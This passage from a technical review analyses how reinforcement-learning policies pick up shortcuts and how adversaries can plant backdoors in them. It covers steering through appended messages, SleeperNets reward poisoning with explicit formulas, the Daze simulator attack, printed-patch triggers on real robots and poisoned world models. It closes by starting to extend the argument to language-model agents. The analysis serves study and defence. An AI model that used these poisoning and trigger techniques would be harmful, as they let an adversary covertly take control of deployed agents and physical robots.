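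Song and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks often generalised better to new levels, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that depth increased shortcut bias. However, the shortcut in Hermann and colleagues' experiments was less predictive than the core feature, while in Song and colleagues' levels both lists could fully determine the right action during training. Network size is therefore a poor guide to how easily a network will adopt a planted feature.

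#### Policy confounding

A learner's own habits can produce a shortcut even when its observations never change. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, the learner sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember what it has seen. Reaching the right goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1.

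In a maze used by Suau and colleagues, a trained learner always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. It can then tell from its position which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. At test time, the researchers added a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the learners slide from one route to the other. PPO learners could no longer choose the correct goal.

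The formal definition compares observing a situation with bringing it about. Under the learner's usual policy, being at the green goal always brings a reward of 1, because the learner only goes there after a green signal. If an experimenter puts the learner there, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Let Φ(s) stand for the parts of the state that the learner uses, and do(Φ(s)) for setting those parts from outside. Policy confounding occurs if, for some state and action,

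R(Φ(s), action) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), action)

where both sides are expected rewards under the policy, or if the probabilities of what comes next differ in the same way.

This kind of failure does not require memory. In another maze, the observation gave the learner's column and row, but the best route stayed in the top row, so the PPO learners came to ignore the row. They failed when an obstacle forced them into the bottom row. Suau and colleagues point out that a table avoids this problem because it never drops a variable that has stopped being useful.

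More varied experience can prevent the failure. DQN learners, which train on stored experience from many earlier policies, handled the ice well with a store of 100,000 steps but got worse with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO learner's actions with random ones also prevented it in the maze with the signal. In a third maze, where the learner had to fetch a key before opening a door, random actions were not enough.

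### What an adversary adds

A learner can come to depend on the wrong feature without being attacked, so finding a shortcut is not evidence of an adversary. However, an adversary can deliberately make a feature both highly predictive and highly available, a combination that otherwise occurs only by accident. In a Cheap Talk MDP, it can do this by sending a simple function of the state that indicates a good action. PPO's input normalisation limits the magnitude of the message, but the adversary can still make it more available by repeating it in several numbers.

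An adversary can also plant a shortcut without the exceptions that would correct it. Random actions help in the maze because they take the learner to places where its position no longer matches the signal. They would not help in this way if the signal were a message computed from the state, because the message would stay correct wherever the learner went. Clean data weaken most unlearnable examples, but a learner in a Cheap Talk MDP receives the message at every step and so has no clean experience.

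This consistency also makes the shortcut harmless while the message function stays the same. Models trained on unlearnable examples fail because test images lack the patterns, and learners in the mazes fail because something pushes them off their usual route. An accidental shortcut fails when the world happens to change, but an adversary that still controls the message after training can choose when the shortcut fails and what the learner sees instead.

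## Steering the trained policy at test time

An adversary that still controls the messages after training can make a shortcut fail. If it also knows how the learner's actions depend on the message, it can choose messages that produce the actions it wants. Lu and colleagues built such an adversary for three of their tasks. This kind of steering works only if the learner has come to rely on an input it does not need, which ordinary training can cause even when the learner sees the whole state.

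### Why a learner relies on a redundant input

Suppose a learner has to predict a target y that always equals the input s. The adversary adds a second input, m = ks, where k is a fixed number. The learner's output is

w₁s + w₂m

Because m = ks throughout training, the output is (w₁ + kw₂)s, and any weights with w₁ + kw₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. With k = 3, the learner could end up with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and ignore the message, or with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/3, and ignore the state.

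Gradient descent selects one of these solutions. After an error d, it adds a·d·s to w₁ and a·d·ks to w₂, where a is the step size. The second change is always k times the first, so if both weights start at 0, w₂ remains equal to kw₁. Putting this into w₁ + kw₂ = 1 gives

w₁ = 1/(1 + k²) and w₂ = k/(1 + k²)

With k = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, the same as for the linear learner whose shortcut was right in every training example. If s is 1 and the step size is 0.05, the first update gives weights of 0.05 and 0.15 and an output of 0.5. The second gives weights of 0.075 and 0.225 and an output of 0.75, and each further update halves the remaining error.

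If the adversary then leaves s at 1 and changes m from 3 to −3, the output again drops from 1 to −0.8, although the learner fits its training data perfectly.

This combination of inputs is not in the training data, because every training example lies on the line m = 3s. Many functions fit those examples perfectly but give different outputs elsewhere. The adversary chose the line, and so influenced the learner's outputs away from it.

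The same thing happens in larger linear problems. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) explains that gradient descent starting from zero can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs, which here are all multiples of (1, k). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, of all the perfect solutions, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For k = 3 that sum is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the solution that ignores the state and 1 for the solution that ignores the message. A designer would prefer the solution that ignores the message, which is far from the one gradient descent finds.

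Varied training would correct this. If k were 3 in half the examples and −3 in the other half, the changes to w₂ would cancel and the learner would end with weights of 1 and 0. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for their one-step control task: when the function behind the redundant inputs varies at random, the policy that performs best on average ignores those inputs. A learner in a Cheap Talk MDP trains with only one such function, and in practice even a few more may not be enough. Song and colleagues trained PPO learners on ten functions per task, and performance on new functions clearly improved in Cartpole and a swimming task but not in some others.

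#### When all inputs have the same scale

The message had more influence than the state in this example because it was three times as large. Lu and colleagues' learners normalise their observations, which removes this difference in scale. If s has a spread of 1, normalising m = 3s turns it into s, so k is effectively 1 and both weights end at 0.5. Changing the message from 1 to −1 then moves the output from 1 to 0. With a message of the usual size, the adversary can therefore cancel the learner's response to the state but not reverse it.

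One way around this is for an adversary with room for n numbers to repeat the message in all of them, so that each weight ends at 1/(n + 1). With nine copies, reversing them all gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, as before. In Cartpole and Pendulum the adversary has room for only two copies, and reversing both gives 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

The adversary can also send larger messages after training than during it. To obtain an output t in state s, it needs

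m = (t − w₁s)/w₂

With both weights at 0.5 and s at 1, an output of −0.8 requires a message of −2.6. This message produces that output if the learner keeps the scaling it used in training and doesn't cut off extreme inputs. Lu and colleagues allow messages between −2π and 2π, so an adversary that used only a small part of this range in training could send larger messages at test time. It is unclear whether their adversary used only a small part.

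A neural network may also favour the message because it is easier to use. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on coloured and textured shapes. In one set of images, shape and colour always went together, so either was enough to give the right label. After training, a linear classifier could read colour from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but it could read shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The features ranked in the same order by how readable they were in an untrained network.

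This is only indirect evidence that a learner would rely on a simple message, because Hermann and Lampinen measured what a network represents rather than what determines its answers. But a learner whose representation of the true state has weakened has less other information to act on when the message changes.

The policy is unlikely to rely on the message either entirely or not at all. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares neural networks with an idealised learner that always uses the features that give the shortest description of the data. As training data grows, the idealised learner switches abruptly from one feature to another, whereas real networks shift gradually. An adversary that can see the state can still steer a policy that relies only partly on the message, because it can compensate for the state's contribution to the output, as in the formula for m.

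#### Learners that respond differently to the same message

Neural networks start from random weights, which makes steering them harder. In the regression problem with k = 3, training moves the weights only in the direction (1, 3). Any part of the starting weights perpendicular to this direction has no effect on the training error, so training leaves it unchanged. The four learners below all start with an output of 0 and end with a perfect fit.

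| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for s = 1, m = 3 | Output for s = 1, m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| −0.3, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.4 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 1.2, −0.4 | 1.3, −0.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

An adversary that does not know the starting weights cannot predict what a message of −3 will do. With the fourth learner, this message pushes the output in the wrong direction.

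A small penalty on large weights would make these learners more alike. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, gradient descent with such a penalty ends close to the solution with the smallest weights, wherever it starts. All four learners would then finish near 0.1 and 0.3. Designers often use this penalty to improve generalisation, but here it would also make the learners easier to steer with the same message.

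### One message function for training and another for afterwards

For this purpose, Lu and colleagues built an adversary from two neural networks. One, f, sends messages during training, as before. The other, h, takes over the channel after training. They use evolution strategies to optimise f and h jointly. Each trial run goes as follows.

1. The search slightly alters the parameters of f and h.
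2. A new learner with random weights trains on its ordinary task with PPO and receives the messages f(s).
3. Training stops and the learner's policy is now fixed. The search draws a goal at random, and h sends messages that depend on the current state and this goal.
4. The search repeats the third step for several goals and scores the pair by how well the learner's behaviour served them.

The training messages from f are useful only if some later messages from h can exploit the resulting learner, and h can exploit it only in ways that f has prepared. Lu and colleagues describe f as creating a backdoor and h as using it. The message from h can differ at every step, unlike the fixed trigger in many other backdoor attacks.

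Only h receives the goal, so the training messages have to make the learner steerable towards any goal the search might draw, rather than one particular goal.

Lu and colleagues stress that h gets a single attempt. It has never practised on the learner it faces, cannot see that learner's parameters and does not change during the attempt. It sees the state at every step, so it can send a different message if the cart drifts too far to the left. But it has no memory, so it would have to send all four learners in the table above the same message in the same state. Messages that leave every learner with a similar response to h should therefore score well in the search.

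The score depends only on the adversary's goal, so the search does not directly favour adversaries that keep the learner good at its own task. Lu and colleagues report on their project page that the learners generally seemed to perform well with the training messages, but they judged this from videos and did not compare scores. To avoid suspicion, an adversary would need the learner to train normally, and could add the learner's return to the score. It is unknown how much control the adversary would lose by doing so.

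### The goals and the comparisons

Lu and colleagues tested one kind of goal in each task.

| Task | What the learner trains to do | What the adversary wants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Keep the pole up | Keep the cart at a randomly chosen point on the track |
| Pendulum | Swing the rod up and hold it upright | Hold the rod near a randomly chosen angle |
| Reacher | Move the arm to a blue circle | Move the arm to a yellow circle at a random position |

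In the videos, each learner pursues its usual goal while it receives messages from f. When the messages come from h instead, the learner immediately switches to the adversary's goal, without further training. The Reacher learner can still see the blue circle, but its arm goes to the yellow one.

Lu and colleagues compared four settings to find out where this control comes from. They call an agent an "oracle" if it has an advantage the real adversary would lack.

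| Setting | Messages during training | What acts at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned pair | From f | h, which has never met this learner |
| Test-time oracle | From f | A message sender that PPO trains on this very learner |
| Oracle with random training messages | From a random network | A message sender that PPO trains on this very learner |
| Direct oracle | None, as there is no learner to steer | A PPO agent that trains on the adversary's goal and chooses the actions itself |

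The gap between the learned pair and the direct oracle measures how much the adversary loses by acting through the learner's policy. Lu and colleagues found that the learned pair performed near-optimally by this standard. It also did nearly as well as the test-time oracle, so training the adversary on the individual learner would have added little.

In both settings with a trained message sender, the sender can train on the learner it has to steer, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training messages. In Reacher, the oracle could not reach the maximum performance when the learner had trained with random messages, so the learned training messages had made the learner easier to steer.

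Lu and colleagues point out this gap only for Reacher. If the oracle did well with random training messages in Cartpole and Pendulum, a learner in a simple task may become steerable just because it trained with a redundant input. The adversary would still have to discover how that learner responds. A fifth setting could have trained h on learners that had received random messages, then given it a single attempt. Comparing this setting with the learned pair would show how much an adversary limited to one attempt gains from controlling the training messages.

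### What the training messages change

To study Pendulum more closely, Lu and colleagues trained ten learners with messages from f and ten with messages from a random network. They then fixed a randomly chosen state, varied only the message, and recorded the learners' actions. In this task, an action is a number that sets how hard the motor turns the rod and in which direction.

With training messages from f, the average action covered a much wider range as the message varied, and the ten learners differed very little. With random training messages, the range was narrower and the learners varied more. A given message has nearly the same effect on every learner that f has prepared, which explains how h can succeed without practice.

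The narrower range is harder to interpret because it is the range of an average. The average can also be flat when learners respond strongly to the message but in different directions. In the table of four regression learners, reversing the message lowers the average output by only 1.2, although the first learner's output falls by 1.8 and the third's by 2.4. Some of the learners with random messages may have been easy to steer individually. Plotting each learner's range separately would have shown whether they were.

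Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in several other states and found that, with messages from f, the action depended on the message in a similar way in all of them. The *Submission Appendix* reports the same for Cartpole, where the measure was the probability of pushing left. In both tasks, one range of messages tends to produce one action and another range a different one, whatever the state. So h only has to work out which action would serve the goal and send a message that produces it.

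A learner like this can still do well in training, when f could be sending messages that lead to good actions. In the regression problem, the fit was perfect even though nine-tenths of the output came from the message.

### How arbitrary the control is

Lu and colleagues claim that their adversary can control the learner "directly and arbitrarily". This can mean that their method accepts any objective the adversary can measure, since the search needs only a score. But the search is not guaranteed to find messages that achieve that objective.

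In a stronger sense, steering would mean that the adversary can make the learner do anything its body allows. This would follow if, for every state s and every action, some message m made the learner take that action. The adversary could then choose actions as freely as the direct oracle. The condition is modest in Cartpole, where each state needs only one message that makes the learner push left and another that makes it push right. In Pendulum, each state needs a message for every strength and direction of turning. The wide range of actions in the plots suggests that the Pendulum learners partly met this condition, at least in the states that Lu and colleagues sampled.

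The goals in the experiments were less demanding because they all resemble what the learner already does. It can balance the pole, and the adversary wants it to do so at a certain place. It can reach for a blue circle, and the adversary wants it to reach for a yellow one.

In Reacher, the adversary might therefore be redirecting a skill instead of dictating each movement. Suppose the training messages repeat the blue circle's position, and the learner comes to aim halfway between the position it sees and the position in the message. If the blue circle is at −4 on some axis and the yellow circle is at 2, a message of 8 makes the learner aim at (−4 + 8)/2 = 2. An adversary with this kind of influence could send the arm to any point within reach, but would find it harder to produce movements the learner never makes when reaching, such as hitting a point at full speed.

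The plots make direct control of actions the more likely explanation in Pendulum and Cartpole. Lu and colleagues published no such plot for Reacher. They could have distinguished between the two explanations by giving the adversary a goal largely unrelated to the learner's task, such as moving the arm back and forth at a set rhythm.

"Near-optimal" here means close to the score of a PPO agent trained directly on the adversary's goal. This standard is sensible because some goals may be physically impossible to achieve perfectly. But PPO does not always find the best policy, so this direct oracle may fall short of the true optimum. As with the train-time results, small gaps between the published curves are hard to judge, and the results for each task come from only one trained pair.

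In the published pseudocode, h receives both the state and the goal, but the test-time oracle's messages depend only on the state. This is probably a simplification in the write-up. If the oracle did not know the goal, matching it would be much less impressive, though the comparison with the direct oracle would be unaffected.

Several conditions favoured the adversary. The test-time goals were of the same kind as those in the search, so the experiments did not test whether h could pursue a new kind of goal without another search. The learners used the same algorithm and network design as in the rehearsals. After training, the adversary controlled the whole message at every step, and the search did not require the later messages to resemble the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues did not test this kind of control in Breakout, the largest of their four tasks.

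The results are still strong evidence that a fixed policy can be steered through an input that never affected its task. They support a claim of precise control over one family of goals in each of three small tasks, but whether the control is arbitrary in the stronger sense remains untested.

### What the same adversary could do to a table

Proposition 1 protects a tabular learner only while the message function stays the same. Lu and colleagues did not analyse what happens when the function is replaced after training, but the answer can be inferred from the proposition.

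During training, the learner visits only pairs of the form (s, f(s)) and changes only their entries. All other entries keep their initial values, which by assumption are the same for every message. After training, h chooses which row the learner reads in each state, and there are only two kinds of row:

- if h(s) = f(s), the learner acts as it learned to act in s
- if h(s) ≠ f(s), the learner acts as it would have done in s before any training

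The adversary can therefore restore untrained behaviour in any state it chooses, but it can't introduce new behaviour. Changing f doesn't help, because by Proposition 1 the learned behaviour is the same for every f.

The simplified two-state pole task shows how much control this leaves. A well-trained learner pushes right when the pole is tilted and left when it is upright, which keeps the pole up. In either state, the opposite push always leaves the pole tilted. Suppose both pushes start with equal entries in each state, so that an untrained learner picks each push with equal probability.

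The adversary's goal is to have the pole tilted as often as possible. With the usual message, the pole is always upright after the push. With an unfamiliar message, the learner picks its push at random, with equal odds, so the pole is tilted after half of the pushes. This is the most the adversary can achieve, whereas a direct oracle could keep the pole tilted all the time. The learner, whose task is to balance the pole, still loses half its reward, which is serious damage.

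The designer's choice of how the learner breaks ties can change how much control the adversary has. If an untrained learner always pushes left when two entries are equal, the adversary can keep a tilted pole tilted indefinitely. But it can never tilt an upright pole, because the trained and untrained learners both push left in that state.

In the regression problem, a table whose entries start at 0 would output 0 for the unfamiliar pair s = 1 and m = −3, however large k was in training. The linear learner instead outputs −0.8 when k is 3, and the adversary can change this output by choosing a different k.

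Proposition 2 provides no protection after training either, because a policy can be optimal in training by acting well only on the pairs that occur there. The linear learner had found a perfect solution on its training data, and the new message still reversed its output. An adversary could install a new behaviour in a table only by changing the rewards or transitions from which the learner computes its entries.

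## Changing rewards or transitions instead of features

An adversary that can alter rewards or transitions can change the training problem so that the behaviour it wants becomes the best policy. Even a tabular learner will then adopt that behaviour in the states it visits, so the adversary does not have to rely on what is easy for the learner to learn.

Changing rewards or transitions also takes less preparation than searching for messages. The reward and simulator attacks below alter a single training run as it happens, without millions of practice runs beforehand.

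### What a backdoor has to achieve

Rathbun and colleagues turned the two goals of a backdoor, success and stealth, into quantities that an adversary can optimise. Write δ(s) for state s with the trigger added, a⁺ for the action the adversary wants, π⁺ for the poisoned policy and π for an honestly trained one. Attack success is

average over states s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

which is the probability of the target action when the trigger is present. Stealth depends on the gap

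average over states s of |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)|

where both values refer to the original task without triggers. The adversary wants the first quantity to be close to 1 and the second close to 0.

For example, suppose the target action in the pole task is a push to the left. If the poisoned learner pushes left with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80 in the three triggered states, attack success is 91%. If its values without the trigger are 49, 48 and 38, and an unpoisoned learner's are 50, 48.5 and 38, the gap is 0.5. Because the gap compares values rather than actions, a poisoned learner can count as perfectly stealthy even if it balances the pole at the other end of the track. Researchers usually report the benign return instead of the gap.

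### When fixed rewards fail

Early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learners used fixed rewards. In a triggered state, the learner received c for the target action and −c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two problems in which this method fails even when c is large.

In the first problem, the target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action costs c at once but lets the learner survive and collect c at every later step. With γ at 0.9, surviving is worth

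−c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = −c + 9c = 8c

so the learner should ignore the trigger. For any c that the adversary settles on, there is a problem of this form that defeats it. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at γ > 1/2, but their sum leaves the first of the later rewards undiscounted. With the usual discounting, the threshold is 2/3, which is still well below the values that designers normally choose.

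The second problem shows a failure of stealth. A fast route to the finish passes through one intermediate state and a slow route passes through two. Reaching the finish earns c, so an honest learner takes the fast route. If the trigger appears in a share β of the states, a learner that obeys it earns an extra βc on average in each intermediate state. The two routes are then worth

fast: γβc + γ²c
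slow: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The slow route is worth more than the fast route when γ > 1 − β. With γ = 0.99 and β = 2%, the slow route is worth 1.010c and the fast route 1.000c, so the learner takes the slow route even when no trigger is present. With β = 0.5%, the fast route is worth more.

Both failures occur because a fixed reward doesn't depend on what the learner can earn later. It may be too small to outweigh high future rewards, or it may make triggered states worth seeking out.

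### Rewards that follow the learner's own values

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the poisoned rewards depend on the learner's current value function. Let s' be the next state. When the learner moves from an ordinary state to one that carries the trigger, the reward becomes

R − γV(δ(s')) + γV(s')

In a triggered state, the reward becomes

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s')

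where s' may itself carry the trigger. The return from a step is its reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. In the first formula, adding γV(δ(s')) leaves R + γV(s'), exactly what the learner would have expected without the trigger. In the second, adding γV(s') leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, however good or bad the consequences.

The pole task shows the size of these corrections. Suppose the tilted pole carries the trigger, and a push to the left topples it (next-state value 38) while a push to the right brings it upright (next-state value 50). With γ at 0.99, the reward for left is 1 − 37.62 = −36.62, and the reward for right is 0 − 49.5 = −49.5. Once the learner adds the discounted value of the next state, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, so it should push left even though this topples the pole.

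Two theorems about the altered problem follow. In triggered states, a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes the target action. In ordinary states, a policy is optimal if and only if it is optimal in those states of the original task. An optimal policy for the altered problem therefore gives the adversary both success and stealth.

The theorems assume that the trigger never occurs in an ordinary state, because otherwise the same observation could require two different actions. They also describe optimal policies, which ordinary PPO may not find. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the altered rewards can grow without limit. In the pole task, where every unaltered reward is 1, a reward of −49.5 would be easy to notice.

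#### What the experiments add

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL, an earlier attack that uses fixed rewards, on learners that used PPO. In the table, the value before the slash is attack success, and the value after it is the benign return as a percentage of an unpoisoned learner's, capped at 100%.

| Task | Fixed rewards | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 57.2% / 91.4% | 100% / 99.0% |
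| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 86.7% / 81.3% | 100% / 96.5% |
| Trade BTC (trading) | 97.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 73.0% / 26.6% | 100% / 97.0% |
| Breakout | 99.8% / 97.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Q*bert | 98.4% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Fixed rewards worked almost perfectly in the two Atari games, so the two counterexamples describe a risk for the adversary rather than the usual outcome. The dilemma is clearest in Car Racing, where a smaller c raised the benign return to 96.2% but reduced attack success to 18.1%.

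The value-dependent term mattered more in some environments than in others. When Rathbun and colleagues removed it from the triggered states, attack success fell from 100% to 22.3% in Car Racing but stayed at 100% in Breakout. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets without this term still did far better than fixed rewards. The researchers attribute this to the adversary seeing a whole episode before choosing what to alter, which the theorems do not cover.

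### From visited states to unseen ones

Neither theorem involves a neural network. A learner using a table with separate entries for triggered states would also learn the target action, but only in the triggered states it visited often enough. If it trained for a million steps on the pole task, which has 160,000 bins, with the trigger present in 0.5% of steps, it would make 5,000 triggered visits, so at least about 97% of the triggered entries would keep their initial values.

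A function approximator can fill this gap by treating the trigger as a feature. In the linear pole example, this could be a third feature that is 3 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the learner's score for pushing left is 2 too low when the pole is tilted and the trigger is present, and the step size is 0.1, one update changes the score in other states as follows.

| State | Inner product with the triggered tilted pole | Change in the score for left |
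|---|---|---|
| Toppling, with trigger | −2 + 9 = 7 | +1.4 |
| Upright, with trigger | 4 + 9 = 13 | +2.6 |
| Toppling, no trigger | −2 | −0.4 |
| Upright, no trigger | 4 | +0.8 |

The learner now favours the target action in triggered states it has never seen. The update also disturbs the learner's output in ordinary states, but ordinary training corrects this without changing the third feature's weight, because that feature is 0 in those states. The attack can therefore become both more successful and stealthier, provided the trigger is easy to tell apart from everything else.

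The experiments support this. Rathbun and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to every observation of an ordinary episode, although it had appeared in at most 0.5% of training steps. In Breakout, that share eventually fell to 0.001%. During training, the learner can have seen the trigger on only a tiny fraction of the test observations, yet it took the target action every time.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

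SleeperNets requires access to the machine on which the learner trains. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked what a simulator's developer could do with much less access. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the designer's own code computes the reward. In this setup, a malicious developer can neither see nor change the rewards.

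Their attack, Daze, works because acting at random does poorly in nearly every task. If the learner takes the target action in a triggered state, the simulator continues as though the trigger had never appeared, and the learner chooses an ordinary action. If the learner does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. The physics stays the same, and the penalty comes from the task's own rewards.

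In the pole task, a learner that obeys the trigger can then push right, for a return of 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If it disobeys, a random push is equally likely to go left, for a return of 1 + 0.99 × 38 = 38.62, so its expected return is at most 44.56. Each further random push lowers that return. Obeying doesn't reduce the return in training because the simulator never carries out the target action from a triggered state, but the real cart does carry it out after training.

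#### The assumption about random actions

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, following it does better than taking one uniformly random action and then following it. They assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one with a higher value in every state, so an optimal policy never acts uniformly at random. Under this assumption, they prove that any optimal policy in the altered problem takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal in the original task.

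Rathbun and colleagues call the assumption weak, but as written it excludes many ordinary tasks. In pole balancing, once the pole has tipped too far to save, pushing it either way is equally useless, so no policy beats random action in that state and no policy is reasonable. Random play can also be the best strategy in a game such as rock-paper-scissors. They reply that the attack still works if the learner may later reach a state where random action is harmful. This is plausible, since even a short loss of control would then be harmful, but they support it with an informal argument and experiments rather than extending the proof.

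#### Results in simulation

The main experiments used PPO learners in three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher. The trigger, an extra number at the end of the observation, appeared in 1% of training steps. The target action set every motor command to −1, which made the robots fall or stop. An attack counted as successful if every command came within 0.2 of the target. The figures are averages over five training runs.

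| Task | Attack success | Benign return with Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in benign return. The average in Half Cheetah was 6% lower, about the size of the variation between runs. The 1% excludes the steps with random actions, which made up another 2.0% of training in Half Cheetah, 0.3% in Hopper and 0.19% in Reacher.

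Adapted versions of the reward-based attacks did much worse in these tasks. TrojDRL succeeded in 20.3% to 65.5% of cases, and SleeperNets in no more than 7.5%. Both attacks were designed for short lists of actions and may have needed a better adaptation, so these results don't show that access to rewards is useless. In four Atari games, SleeperNets succeeded in 100% of cases and Daze in 97.6% to 99.9%.

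Daze also worked on learners that depend more on value estimates. With TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, attack success was at least 99.5% in the three robot tasks. With DQN, it was 95.0% in Q*bert and 90.1% in Breakout when the trigger appeared in 1% of steps. Any resistance these learners have to messages does not protect them from Daze, because its penalty acts through the values they learn. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 was more vulnerable than PPO because TD3 learns directly that the states with random actions have low value.

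### From the simulator to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned policies to real robots with depth cameras. They believe this is the first demonstration of its kind. A small wheeled Turtlebot2 had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection. A larger Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger in both tasks was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in the camera's view.

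Without the foam, both robots completed their tasks. With the foam present, the first drove forward and hit the other robot, while the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The published success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos and plots of the robots' speeds over a few runs, so it shows that the behaviour can transfer but not how reliably. The benign return in the ball task was 11% lower than without poisoning.

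#### A trigger that reaches only one sensor

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, and someone who places an object in the room may be able to change only the camera image. Huang, Ye and colleagues studied this case in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), using a TurtleBot3 that navigates by camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The trigger, a printed patch on the floor, changed the image but not the laser readings, so it appeared in many different combinations of inputs.

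They trained the policy on a family of patterns from a generative model, rather than one fixed pattern, and varied the patterns' size and lighting. They also placed the patches in the training steps that mattered most to the policy update. The table shows the results on the physical robot with PPO.

| Attack | Robot reaches its goal without the patch | Robot follows the adversary's command with the patch |
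|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL, which selects influential states | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| The same with one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |

The low figure for SleeperNets is consistent with its theorems. They cover the triggered states of the training problem, but a printed patch on a real floor produces images the learner has never seen, so the adversary then depends on how the network generalises.

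Huang and colleagues offer an explanation but no guarantee. They argue that the error averaged over many patterns varies less with the laser readings than the error for a single pattern. This is true for a typical single pattern, but the error for a well-chosen one could vary even less. The robot also encounters only one printed pattern at a time, so any benefit must come from the variety of patterns in training.

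A larger weakness of the comparison is that the method's advantage over the other attacks may come partly from extra access rather than from the patches. The threat model lets the adversary alter only a small part of the training data, but the method also adds updates that push the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control over part of the training algorithm.

### When the simulator is itself a neural network

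A world model is a simulator that a neural network has learned from data. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state changes after an action. A designer can download one and train a policy on its predictions, or use it to search for a good plan at every step.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the World Lies* that an adversary can plant a backdoor by poisoning only the model that the designer downloads. The adversary loses access after releasing the model. The designer then chooses the rewards and trains with clean data, and the trigger never appears during training.

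The poisoned model maps any observation containing the trigger to a chosen region of latent states. It predicts that in this region the target action keeps things stable, while every other action leads to a dead end. A policy trained on these predictions learns to take the target action there. The altered transitions exist only in the model's predictions, but the policy still takes the target action in the actual task when the trigger appears.

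The table gives the average returns of newly trained policies in simulated walking and running tasks.

| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 957.8 | 961.3 | 41.9 |
| Cheetah run | 874.4 | 860.6 | 0.7 |
| Quadruped walk | 697.4 | 519.1 | 208.9 |
| Walker run | 490.7 | 445.2 | 40.2 |

The trigger alone does little harm to clean models. It left the return in Walker walk at 940 and lowered it in Cheetah run only from 887 to 875. The attack was less stealthy on the four-legged robot, which lost about a quarter of its return even without the trigger.

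The last row covers a change of task. Riaño and colleagues prepared the model for walking, and the designer then used it to train a running policy. The trigger still ruined performance, but precise control carried over less well, since the adversary controlled only four of the six motor commands and the other two went almost fully in the opposite direction.

The attack also worked on controllers that plan. In four tasks, poisoning the models lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 8 percentage points when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the success rate was 1.3% to 28.7%, compared with 66.7% to 86.7% without it. The planner had no learned policy for the adversary to corrupt, so it must have found the target action through its own search.

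This attack alters both the predicted transitions and the features. When Riaño and colleagues removed the part that moves triggered observations to the chosen region, the return in Walker walk was 942 with the trigger and 952 without it. The altered predictions were still in place, but the trigger no longer led to them. The attack needs function approximation because a table built from the designer's clean observations would have no trained entry for a triggered one. All these results come from simulation, and no one has proved that the designer's training must find the target action.

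The table below compares these attacks with steering through appended messages.

| Attack | What the adversary can alter | Guarantee | What it controls afterwards | Role of function approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, Lu and colleagues | A redundant input | None | Behaviour towards one family of goals in each task | Needed to install any new behaviour |
| Fixed reward poisoning | Observations and rewards in some training steps | None, and counterexamples exist | One action | Spreads the action to unseen triggered states |
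| SleeperNets | The same, after each episode | Optimal policies achieve success and stealth | One action | Spreads the action to unseen triggered states |
| Daze | Observations and the effects of actions in a simulator | The same, if random action is never optimal | One action | Spreads the action to unseen triggered states |
| Printed patches, Huang and colleagues | Camera images and part of the policy's training | None | One driving behaviour | Needed for new images and laser readings |
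| World model, Riaño and colleagues | The weights of a released model | None | One action, sometimes only in part | Needed because training never includes the trigger |

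## What follows for learned policies in general

The attacks described so far worked on policies for simulated tasks and a few small robots. Many learned systems in use today are much larger. Some are language models that act as agents, which means that they use tools or websites to carry out tasks. A general argument suggests that these systems may be vulnerable too:

1. An adversary that controlled only a redundant input could steer small neural-network policies.
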